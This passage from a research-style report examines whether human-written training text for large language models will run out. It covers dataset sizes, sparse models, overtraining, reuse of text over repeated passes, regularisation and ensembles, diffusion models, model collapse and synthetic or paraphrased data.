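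The bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI do not publish dataset sizes for their leading models. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes, which runs to August 2025, includes no Claude or Gemini models. Villalobos and colleagues inferred the data behind GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from estimates of their compute, and got about 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. That is nearly four times the largest disclosed figure and half the effective stock, but it looks like another estimate based on compute, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

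### Sparse models and overtraining

Llama 3.1 used about 40% more text than the formula prescribes, but the sparse models used roughly 4 to 11 times the prescribed amount. If Grok 4 had used as much text per active parameter as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would have needed about 240 trillion tokens, most of the effective stock, instead of 41 trillion. Training could therefore use up the supply years earlier than forecast, depending on why these models use so much text and whether the largest ones do the same.

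Part of the explanation is that the Chinchilla ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter, which is twenty times the Chinchilla ratio, but only 22 per total parameter, which is almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio. *On AI scaling*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the best ratio for active parameters rises as models become sparser. By its estimate, Llama 3.1 405B would do best with about 37 tokens per parameter, but a version that left 97% of its parameters unused for each token would need about 220 per active parameter.

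With 220 in place of 20 in the formula, a run would use up 400 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a small fraction of the compute in the original forecast. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would happen about a year and a half sooner. The estimate of 220 is rough, but it is fairly clear that the change brings the date forward, and most developers who disclose their designs have moved to sparse models.

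Overtraining would also use up the supply sooner. Villalobos and colleagues modelled the costs and revenues of a company that sells access to its models and found that overtraining by as much as 100 times could be profitable. In their terms, overtraining by five times means using five times the usual number of tokens per parameter. At a fixed compute budget, that takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, because the model shrinks as the dataset grows. With fivefold overtraining, the stock would run out in 2027, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With hundredfold overtraining, it would have run out in 2025, but no disclosed dataset comes close to the size of the stock.

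Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent ones have 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla study recommended. The biggest models may not follow this trend, because overtraining wastes compute and the waste is most expensive in the largest runs. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of close to 100, but the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of only 10. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* works through a more moderate case of 60 tokens per parameter, in which a run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 260 trillion tokens. Such a run would occupy 500,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months.

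A company short of text can also go the other way and train a larger model on less. *On AI scaling* gives a rule of thumb that a ratio of tokens to parameters ten times above or below the best one is about as bad as losing half the compute. So a developer could use 2 tokens per parameter instead of 20 and, with about twice as much compute, get similar results from less than half the text. Companies therefore have a reason to start using less text well before it runs out, which makes them less likely to hit the limit suddenly in any particular year.

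### Slower growth in compute, and other uses for it

All these dates assume that training compute keeps growing at close to its past rate, but the supply of chips seems to be growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew only that fast, the hundredfold increase from Grok 4 would take five years instead of three, and the date would move to 2030.

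For now, though, the largest training runs can grow faster than the world's total AI computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one frontier run used about 2.5% of the installed total during training. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, the run would take up all of it in about five years. The leading companies are also still increasing their budgets quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

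They do not have to spend that compute on pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for a pause in the growth of pretraining runs: companies ran short of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance. One such method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs very little human text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, and generated trillions of tokens of its own while training on them.

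How long this postpones exhaustion depends on whether pretraining keeps growing. If half of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to later stages, the other half would need 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. But shifting half the compute once delays exhaustion by only about five months if total compute is growing fivefold a year. For a long delay, pretraining's share would have to keep falling. The flat disclosed totals since early 2025 are consistent with a falling share, but also with a shortage of good new text or limited budgets at the companies disclosing them.

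In O'Brien's *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’* (2024), the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto questioned whether demand has to grow. He argued that developers do not necessarily need larger and larger models, because they can also make progress with models specialised for particular tasks. The forecast gives the date at which developers would run out if existing trends continued, so it does not contradict him.

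The publications Epoch AI listed in early December 2026 did not include a new forecast to replace the one from 2024. *AI in 2030*, which restates that forecast most fully, keeps the same range for the stock and finds that training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially if developers overtrain. It also estimates that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, which would be enough for pretraining datasets to keep growing until 2030 if models gain as much from that data as from text. The 2024 study was less optimistic, concluding that images and video were too scarce to prevent a bottleneck.

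## How far can the same text be reused?

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again. Each extra pass uses as much compute as the first but improves the model less, and too many passes make the model worse. Any forecast of when text will run out depends on how much these passes help, because about two thirds of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens comes from counting text more than once.

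### What a repeated token is worth

Until 2023, most developers of large language models used their training text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested what further passes would add. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. In one comparison between two models of the largest size, one made a single pass over 178 billion tokens and the other made four passes over 44 billion. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

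They then adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of training tokens with a smaller number, D′, which discounts the repeats:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R\* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the experiments put it at about 15. Four passes over 10 trillion tokens means R = 3, so:

D′ = 10 + 10 × 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 37 trillion tokens

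The model processes 40 trillion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 37 trillion fresh ones. The table continues the calculation.

| Passes over 10 trillion tokens | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 trillion | 0.97 |
| 4 | 37 trillion | 0.85 |
| 8 | 66 trillion | 0.65 |
| 16 | 105 trillion | 0.38 |
| 40 | 149 trillion | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 160 trillion | 0 |

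Returns diminish noticeably after the first few passes over the text, and passes beyond about 16 add little. But the formula overstates the value of repetition because it leaves out any harm from extra passes. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that it badly underestimates the loss of some runs that repeat the data many times, such as those with 44 passes.

Too much repetition causes overfitting. A model that sees the same text often enough begins to memorise it, including details that don't help it predict other text, and its loss on new text rises.

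More recent measurements show repeated text losing value much sooner. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of each size once on different amounts of fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would have matched each repeated run. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after roughly this many passes:

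2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here D counts every token processed, including repeats. Repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after between ten and eleven at 300. The 2023 formula puts this point at about 25 passes. If repeated tokens average half the value of fresh ones after five passes, five passes over 10 trillion tokens are worth 30 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 45 trillion under the 2023 formula.

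Chai and Xiong also found that the damage from repetition grows almost in proportion to (R × N)/U, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. A larger model therefore overfits sooner on the same text. On a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also reports that repetition does more harm when the model is larger or the body of text is smaller.

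### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

These results depend on the training method, and developers chose the usual settings to suit a single pass over plentiful text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much better a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,600 novels.

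With ordinary settings, adding passes or parameters helped only up to a point. A model with 300 million parameters improved over the first passes and then got worse. Increasing the model's size also soon stopped helping, even when the researchers chose the best number of passes for each size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had seven parameters for every token of text, which gave it plenty of capacity to memorise.

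Regularisation is the general name for methods that discourage memorising. The method that Kim and colleagues relied on, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. They found that the best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one. With weight decay tuned in this way, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

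L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

An infinitely large model would reach 3.43, whereas the best result with ordinary settings was 3.75.

An ensemble did better still. The researchers trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and text order, and averaged their predictions. With three 300-million-parameter models, the ensemble beat the 3.43 that a single model of unlimited size would reach. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn only some of the useful clues in text, and separately trained models learn different ones.

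Kim and colleagues expressed the gains in terms of data by calculating how much text the ordinary method would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving at that limit | Data saving of the best models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

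The headline figure of 5.17 assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The figure of 3.75 comes from five trained models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Both measure the reduction in text needed compared with a method that already repeats the text, so these gains would come on top of the gain from repetition.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, since every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids most of this by training a single student model on the ensemble's output. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size, with a loss of 3.36 compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the single model. Even text generated by one 300-million-parameter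 model could be used to train a new model of the same size that did better than the first, provided that the new model also trained on the original text.

Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold data saving in a more practical setting, extra mathematics training for an existing 3-billion-parameter model. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison favors the ensemble because the single model used the original settings. A smaller batch size alone, which means updating the model more often during training, had raised the score after training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and it might have helped the model trained on 73 billion too.

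*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a challenge run by the research company Q Labs, took the same ideas further. An ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. The team also ran some of each model's middle layers several times per token, which adds computation without adding parameters.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Q Labs, later raised the saving to 12.9 times in *q0*. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch, then raised the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution. After a warm-up period, each new copy also learned to match the predictions of the one before it. After about 56 passes, their ensemble matched an ensemble of eight models trained separately for 32 passes each, or 256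 in total.

Even so, the method uses a lot of compute to save a modest amount of text. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a 1.8-billion-parameter model for 256 passes over 100 million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the repeated layers. A compute-optimal run on a billion fresh tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much.

### Learning to fill in the gaps

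An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so every pass over a sentence sets it the same exercise. A diffusion language model learns by filling gaps. The training procedure masks a random share of the tokens, and the model has to recover them from whatever remains on either side. On the next pass the gaps are in different places. The model therefore practises predicting the words in many different orders, and memorising one set of answers is less useful. (Paraphrasing also varies what the model sees, but by changing the words themselves.)

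Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that diffusion models overtake ordinary language models when text is scarce and reused many times. In their largest test, which made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code (about 1.5 trillion tokens in total), a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters outperformed an ordinary model trained under matched conditions.

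A companion study, Ni, Liu and colleagues' *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), estimates how many passes diffusion models can make over the same text before their loss rises. It predicts about 1,100 passes for a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion distinct tokens, though most of those passes would add very little. In a single pass, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary models for the same compute.

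It now looks as though most of the advantage came from regularisation, which ordinary models can have too. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces it to the random removal of tokens and reports that ordinary models can match it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on 100 million tokens, taking their diffusion settings from *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). With standard weight decay, a 257-million-parameter diffusion model did beat an ordinary one, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay in both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two are roughly level.)

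Ni and colleagues added noise to ordinary models and concluded that it could not close the gap. Xu and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point because they gave both kinds of model strong regularisation before comparing them.

Masking still helped when Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from both a clean and a partly masked copy of each passage. It lowered the loss at every model size they tried, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that the benefit is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, but the method requires processing each passage twice.

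Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined several such changes in a model with 150 million parameters, trained on 75 million tokens. They replaced 5% of the input tokens with random ones, reversed about half of the passages, and sometimes had the model predict a token up to five places ahead. The ordinary model reached its lowest loss, 4.015, after 16 passes, while the altered one kept improving until pass 68 and reached 3.805. However, they used a weight decay of only 0.033, and Kim and colleagues had found 0.8 best for a model of that size. Stronger weight decay alone might have produced part of the gain.

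### The time that many passes take

Training adjusts the parameters after each batch, a group of passages that the chips process together. Large batches are convenient because developers can split each one across thousands of chips, but *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that they are a poor choice for repeated text. With 1 billion distinct tokens and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, cutting the batch from 512 passages to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes through the text from 8 to 20. Smaller batches make the adjustments noisier, which probably makes it harder for the model to memorise the text.

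Min improved the result further by cutting the documents into new passages on every pass and by regularising the part of the model that represents individual tokens. The best number of passes rose to 32 and the loss fell to 2.946. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next is much worse than spreading the repeats over the whole training run.

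Small batches slow down training because they require more steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Min gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens. According to the fitted curves, the best stopping point is about 214 passes over the data, with batches of 1,536 passages. That takes 340 million steps, which at 2.1 seconds each would occupy 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips for 22.6 years.

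By the 6ND estimate, the run would take about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The obstacle is training time rather than total compute, and adding chips shortens it only up to a point. Min projects that splitting the model over eight times as many chips would make a run of this size about 3.75 times faster, but it would still take around six years.

Min describes these numbers as illustrative because they lie far outside the range of the experiments, so they should not be taken as a forecast. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest body of text had 3 billion tokens, so the example extrapolates by a factor of nearly 50 in model size and more than 3,000 in text. It also involves about 140 distinct tokens per parameter, while none of the measured runs had more than 20. After 214 passes, further repetition would gain almost nothing. Each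 pass would take about five and a half weeks at the projected speed, so four passes would take about five months, and Min found that larger batches work better when time is short.

### Do the savings carry over to frontier models?

Training on the same text for a few passes is fairly safe. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four passes in runs that processed hundreds of billions of tokens, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the value of repetition depends more on the ratio of text to parameters than on the absolute size of the model. By their measure, five passes at 20 tokens per parameter multiply the effective amount of text by about 3, and ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter multiply it by about 5.5. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a factor of 2 to 5, so their estimate of the effective stock needs no large correction.

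Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are likely to fall at the lower end of that range. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared them with dense models, which use all of them. When both had 80 million active parameters, repetition began to hurt the dense models at about eight passes and the sparse ones at four. By 32 passes, the sparse models, which usually perform better, were worse than the dense ones. Overfitting depended on total parameters, including those not used for a given token. With strong dropout or masking, sparse models stayed ahead of dense ones even beyond 64 passes, but no method fully matched training on fresh text.

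Jha and colleagues also compared repeating the best text with accepting worse text. A single pass over unfiltered web pages gave better results than 32 passes over a strictly filtered selection, and they expect moderate filtering with some repetition to beat both. Developers who run short of text therefore have good reason to relax their filters before repeating the best pages dozens of times.

The larger savings are much less certain. If the 3.75-fold and 5.17-fold savings estimated by Kim and colleagues held at the frontier, they would postpone exhaustion by about 1.5 and 1.9 years at the historical growth rate of datasets. Kim and colleagues found similar savings at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from fitted curves that the advantage persists with more text. But 10 trillion tokens is about 6,000 times as much text as the largest amount they tested.

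These experiments also differ from DeepSeek-V3 in how much text they used relative to model size. The five-model ensemble had one token of text for every seven parameters in each model, and the Slowrun models had one for every 18. DeepSeek-V3 had 22 tokens for every parameter, including parameters that are idle for any given token. A model that is small relative to its text is less able to overfit, so it should gain less from methods that prevent overfitting. Results from Xu and colleagues also suggest this, since masking helped their largest models about five times as much as their smallest.

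Developers could copy the small experiments more faithfully by building far larger models, but this would take an enormous amount of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the data, as Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles suggests, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With unlimited text, that would have been enough compute for a balanced run on 21 billion tokens. Here it made 200 million tokens as useful as 750 million. Scaling the experiment up proportionally to 10 trillion tokens would take five models with 70 trillion parameters each and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 700 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

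Developers also can't multiply the reported gains together, because many of these methods fix the same problem. Min found that heavy weight decay matters much less once the batch size is right, and Xu and colleagues found that most of diffusion's advantage disappears once ordinary models have strong weight decay. Some methods, such as tuning weight decay or reshuffling documents between passes, take so little extra compute that they are worth adopting anyway. Even those that use much more compute become more attractive as compute outgrows the supply of text. For now, a frontier developer can reasonably plan on a threefold gain from reuse, while savings of five or ten times come from small experiments.

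## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

A developer who runs short of new text can have a model write more instead of repeating the same pages in training. This synthetic data takes only computing power to produce, and developers already use a lot of it, as Arcee did for Trinity Large. The usual objection is that a model learned to write from human text, so its output can only be a worse copy.

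### Model collapse

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took a Meta language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They then trained the next model on that dataset and had it write the dataset for the model after it.

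The writing got worse in later generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with a slightly muddled paragraph on architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models also became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. But using charts from an earlier version of the study, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every training set, the decline was minor.

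They named the process model collapse, and it starts with the loss of rare cases. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates why with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is about a 16% chance that they never get a 2. If they then reweight the die to match those results, it can never show a 2 again.

The same thing happens with text. If something has probability q of turning up in each of M samples, the chance that it turns up in none of them is

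(1 − q)^M

Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly and writes a million sentences. A fact found in one of every million training sentences has a 37% chance of not appearing in the model's text at all. For a fact ten times as common, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If each new model trains only on a million sentences written by the previous one, a lost fact cannot come back, so the risk builds up. After five generations, the rarer fact has a 73% chance of having disappeared, and the more common one has about a 4% chance.

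Real models make this worse because a small network blurs distinctions in the data, and developers often generate text with settings that favour likely wording. Shumailov and colleagues, for example, used beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) argues that such settings cut off the rare end of the distribution, so more data helps less than usual and the next model loses some of its skills.

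Losing all variety takes far longer than losing rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in the idealised setting, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of its variety. With a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. The calculation is too simple to be a forecast, but it suggests that the main concern is losing rare knowledge.

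### Keeping the human text

In the *Nature* experiment, each generation's text replaced most or all of the earlier text, whereas on the web new text is added to the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations by training small models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new dataset of the same size. The loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

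The growing dataset does not fully explain this. When the researchers let a purely synthetic dataset grow at the same rate, the models still deteriorated, though more slowly.

A simplified mathematical version, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to the previous generation's output, shows why. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error added by generation i shrinks as 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, the added error shrinks only as 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit.

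The experiment shows that keeping the starting data prevents decline, but because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, it provides little evidence about the variety of real human writing. In a parallel test with an image model, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Much of the later dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who worked on both the 2024 experiments and the survey of definitions, expects no catastrophic decline under realistic conditions. But in the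 survey, he and his colleagues predict that models will lose some rare cases and that scaling laws may change.

Some theoretical results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof of "strong model collapse", in which training data that is only 0.1% synthetic can stop a model from improving. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause harm, though it lists accumulating real data as a remedy. Whether synthetic text counts as harmful depends partly on what it is compared with. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), for example, defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A developer who has run out of natural data cannot train that model. The realistic alternative is to repeat old text, and synthetic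 text can work better than repetition while still being worse than fresh human writing.

Results from large-scale training also look better than the pessimistic theory predicts. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports no sign of degradation when models trained on a mixture of natural text and rephrased web pages, even though the rephrased text contained a narrower range of word sequences. However, that was a single round, and collapse happens over many. Recent work has turned to the slower loss of rare cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) notes that several studies found accumulation prevents complete collapse, and tries to forecast how likely a model is to lose most of its coverage of rare cases within a given number of rounds.

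### Paraphrasing web pages

The most direct way to make synthetic text is to have a model rewrite existing pages, for instance as questions and answers or as an encyclopedia entry. The facts stay roughly the same while the wording changes, so the model being trained learns to predict the same content in several forms. Rewriting also cleans up messy pages.

Rewritten text can be useful. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, built a dataset of rewritten text called *BeyondWeb* (2025) and compared it with the synthetic part of *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a refined version of Common Crawl. Models trained on BeyondWeb scored higher on average over 14 tests, by 3.1 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. The comparison shows that some ways of rewriting are better than others, but not whether rewriting a page is better than repeating it.

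Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested that choice directly. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, then added either further passes over the same text or paraphrases of it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document, as questions, mathematics problems, lists of frequently asked questions or tables. To compare the two methods, they extended the Chinchilla formula:

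L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηS)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, S is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each of those relative to a fresh token. As S grows, η falls, so the total benefit levels off at a ceiling. In the 2023 formula for repetition, that ceiling was about 15 times the original text for every model. Qin and colleagues found that the ceiling falls as models get larger and as text per parameter increases, and that it falls much faster for paraphrasing. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, doubling model size lowers the ceiling by about a quarter for repetition and by nearly 60% for paraphrasing.

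Their fitted constants give the following ceilings, as multiples of the fresh text. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the models they trained.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 14 times | 35 times |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |
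| 7 billion | 560 billion | 0.8 times | 0.004 times |

Qin and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing stops helping models with at least 7 billion parameters when the data budget is at least four times the Chinchilla amount. They treat model size and data budget as separate limits in one place and combine them in another. The difference matters little because, by their constants, paraphrasing already gives a model with 7 billion parameters almost no benefit at the ordinary ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

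This prediction deserves some doubt. When the researchers fitted their formula to the two smallest model sizes and predicted the losses of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8%, which is often larger than the differences between the methods being compared. The prediction also extrapolates by another factor of twelve in model size. BeyondWeb's advantage at 8 billion parameters would be surprising if the quality of rewritten text hardly mattered at that size, though the two studies measured different things.

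The choice of paraphraser may explain much of the pattern. A paraphraser with 1.7 billion parameters contains far more knowledge than a model with 30 million, and some of that knowledge probably ends up in the paraphrases. The small model would then be learning new information as well as training on reworded pages. A model with 7 billion parameters has much less to gain from the same paraphraser. If this explanation is right, a stronger paraphraser would raise the limit, but developers of the largest models would still have trouble finding one that contains more knowledge than their own model will.

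### Writing one document from another

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did without a stronger teacher by having a model learn to write synthetic text from its own training data. Documents are often related, like a scientific paper and the code that implements it, but ordinary pretraining treats each one separately, so a model may not learn the connection.

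The researchers first search the training data for pairs of similar documents. They use a small outside model to measure similarity, so the procedure isn't quite self-contained. They then train an already pretrained model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Finally, they run this model on documents from the whole collection to produce a large amount of new text, and train a fresh model on the old and new text together.

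In the smaller of two experiments, three models with 3 billion parameters each trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline was limited to 10 billion distinct real tokens, which it went through 20 times. The second model went through the same real text 12.5 times and also trained on 75 billion synthetic tokens. The third, the "oracle", had 200 billion distinct real tokens. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests was 47.7% for the baseline, 50.0% with synthetic text and 53.2% for the oracle. Synthetic text therefore delivered 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real text.

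In the larger experiment, with 50 billion distinct tokens and a trillion in total, the share was 48%. The oracle in that experiment had only about ten times as much real text, because the researchers ran out of distinct documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the work, gives 58% for a model with 6 billion parameters. The claim that the method recovers up to about 60% of the gain comes from that figure.

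These percentages refer to test scores, not amounts of text. Yang and colleagues note that scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. On that assumption, a developer would get 42% of the gain from 20 times more text by using about 3.5 times more (20^0.42), and 58% by using about 5.7 times more. If these multiples held for frontier models, they would postpone the exhaustion of human text by roughly one and a half to two years at the historical growth rate of datasets.

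Synthetic text may help less than these results suggest. Twenty passes is probably too many for a model with so little text per parameter, and the baseline might have done better with fewer passes or stronger weight decay. The effects in the larger experiment were also small enough that chance could have affected the results. Average accuracy rose by only 0.84 points, and the synthetic text did better than the oracle on two of the six tests. Frontier developers also have hundreds of times as much text as Yang and colleagues used.

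An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. For example, a real forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego complained of average baristas at Café Lestat, but a synthetic version called them amazing. The synthetic text is therefore an unreliable source for such details. The model trained on it still improved, presumably because it learned more from the connections between documents than it lost through the errors.

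### Training on patterns instead of language

Some researchers have tried to do without human text for part of training. They hope a model can learn general skills, such as spotting a rule and applying it, from artificial patterns that a computer can produce in unlimited amounts. Training on these patterns before the model sees any language is called pre-pretraining.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained language models on sequences generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding one of a few symbols, and at every step one fixed rule sets each cell's new symbol from those of its neighbours. They used small random neural networks as the rules and removed the more predictable sequences by keeping only those that a file-compression program found hard to shrink. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the grids before it. A model with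 1.6 billion parameters that trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences before ordinary pretraining reached a perplexity 5.7% lower than one that did not.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced one of these experiments with a model of 400 million parameters and got a similar improvement of 5.4%. They then reduced only the random starting values of the numbers that represent individual tokens. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, more than the automata had, and pre-pretraining no longer gave an advantage. Much of the original gain seems to have come from compensating for poor starting values.

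The artificial phase did help when text was very scarce. Added on top of normal training, it improved a well-initialised model that had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. The benefit also depended on the extra compute. When the researchers kept total compute fixed and allowed 100 million tokens of text, more passes over the text gave a lower loss than any of the artificial patterns they tried. The same held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

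Part of the problem is that the models started to lose their skill at predicting the automata as soon as language training began. Mixing the patterns into every batch preserved the skill but did not significantly improve the models' handling of language. Lee and colleagues also reported gains on reasoning tests after further training, and Stern and colleagues acknowledge that pre-pretraining may help with narrower abilities that their broad tests would miss. But pre-pretraining is currently a worse substitute for missing text than training on the same text again.

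### Can a model add information it never received?

All of these methods face an objection in principle. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that a model whose training text ends in 2024 has no information about what experiments in 2025 found, or how policies introduced since then have worked out. It can recombine what people wrote, but someone still has to observe the world to learn these results.

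Information theory has an exact version of this, called the data-processing inequality. If W is the state of the world, T the human text about it, and S synthetic text that a model produces from T alone, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting can lose information about the world but cannot create any. Random choices during generation add variety, but the variety has nothing to do with the facts, as the amazing baristas of Café Lestat show.

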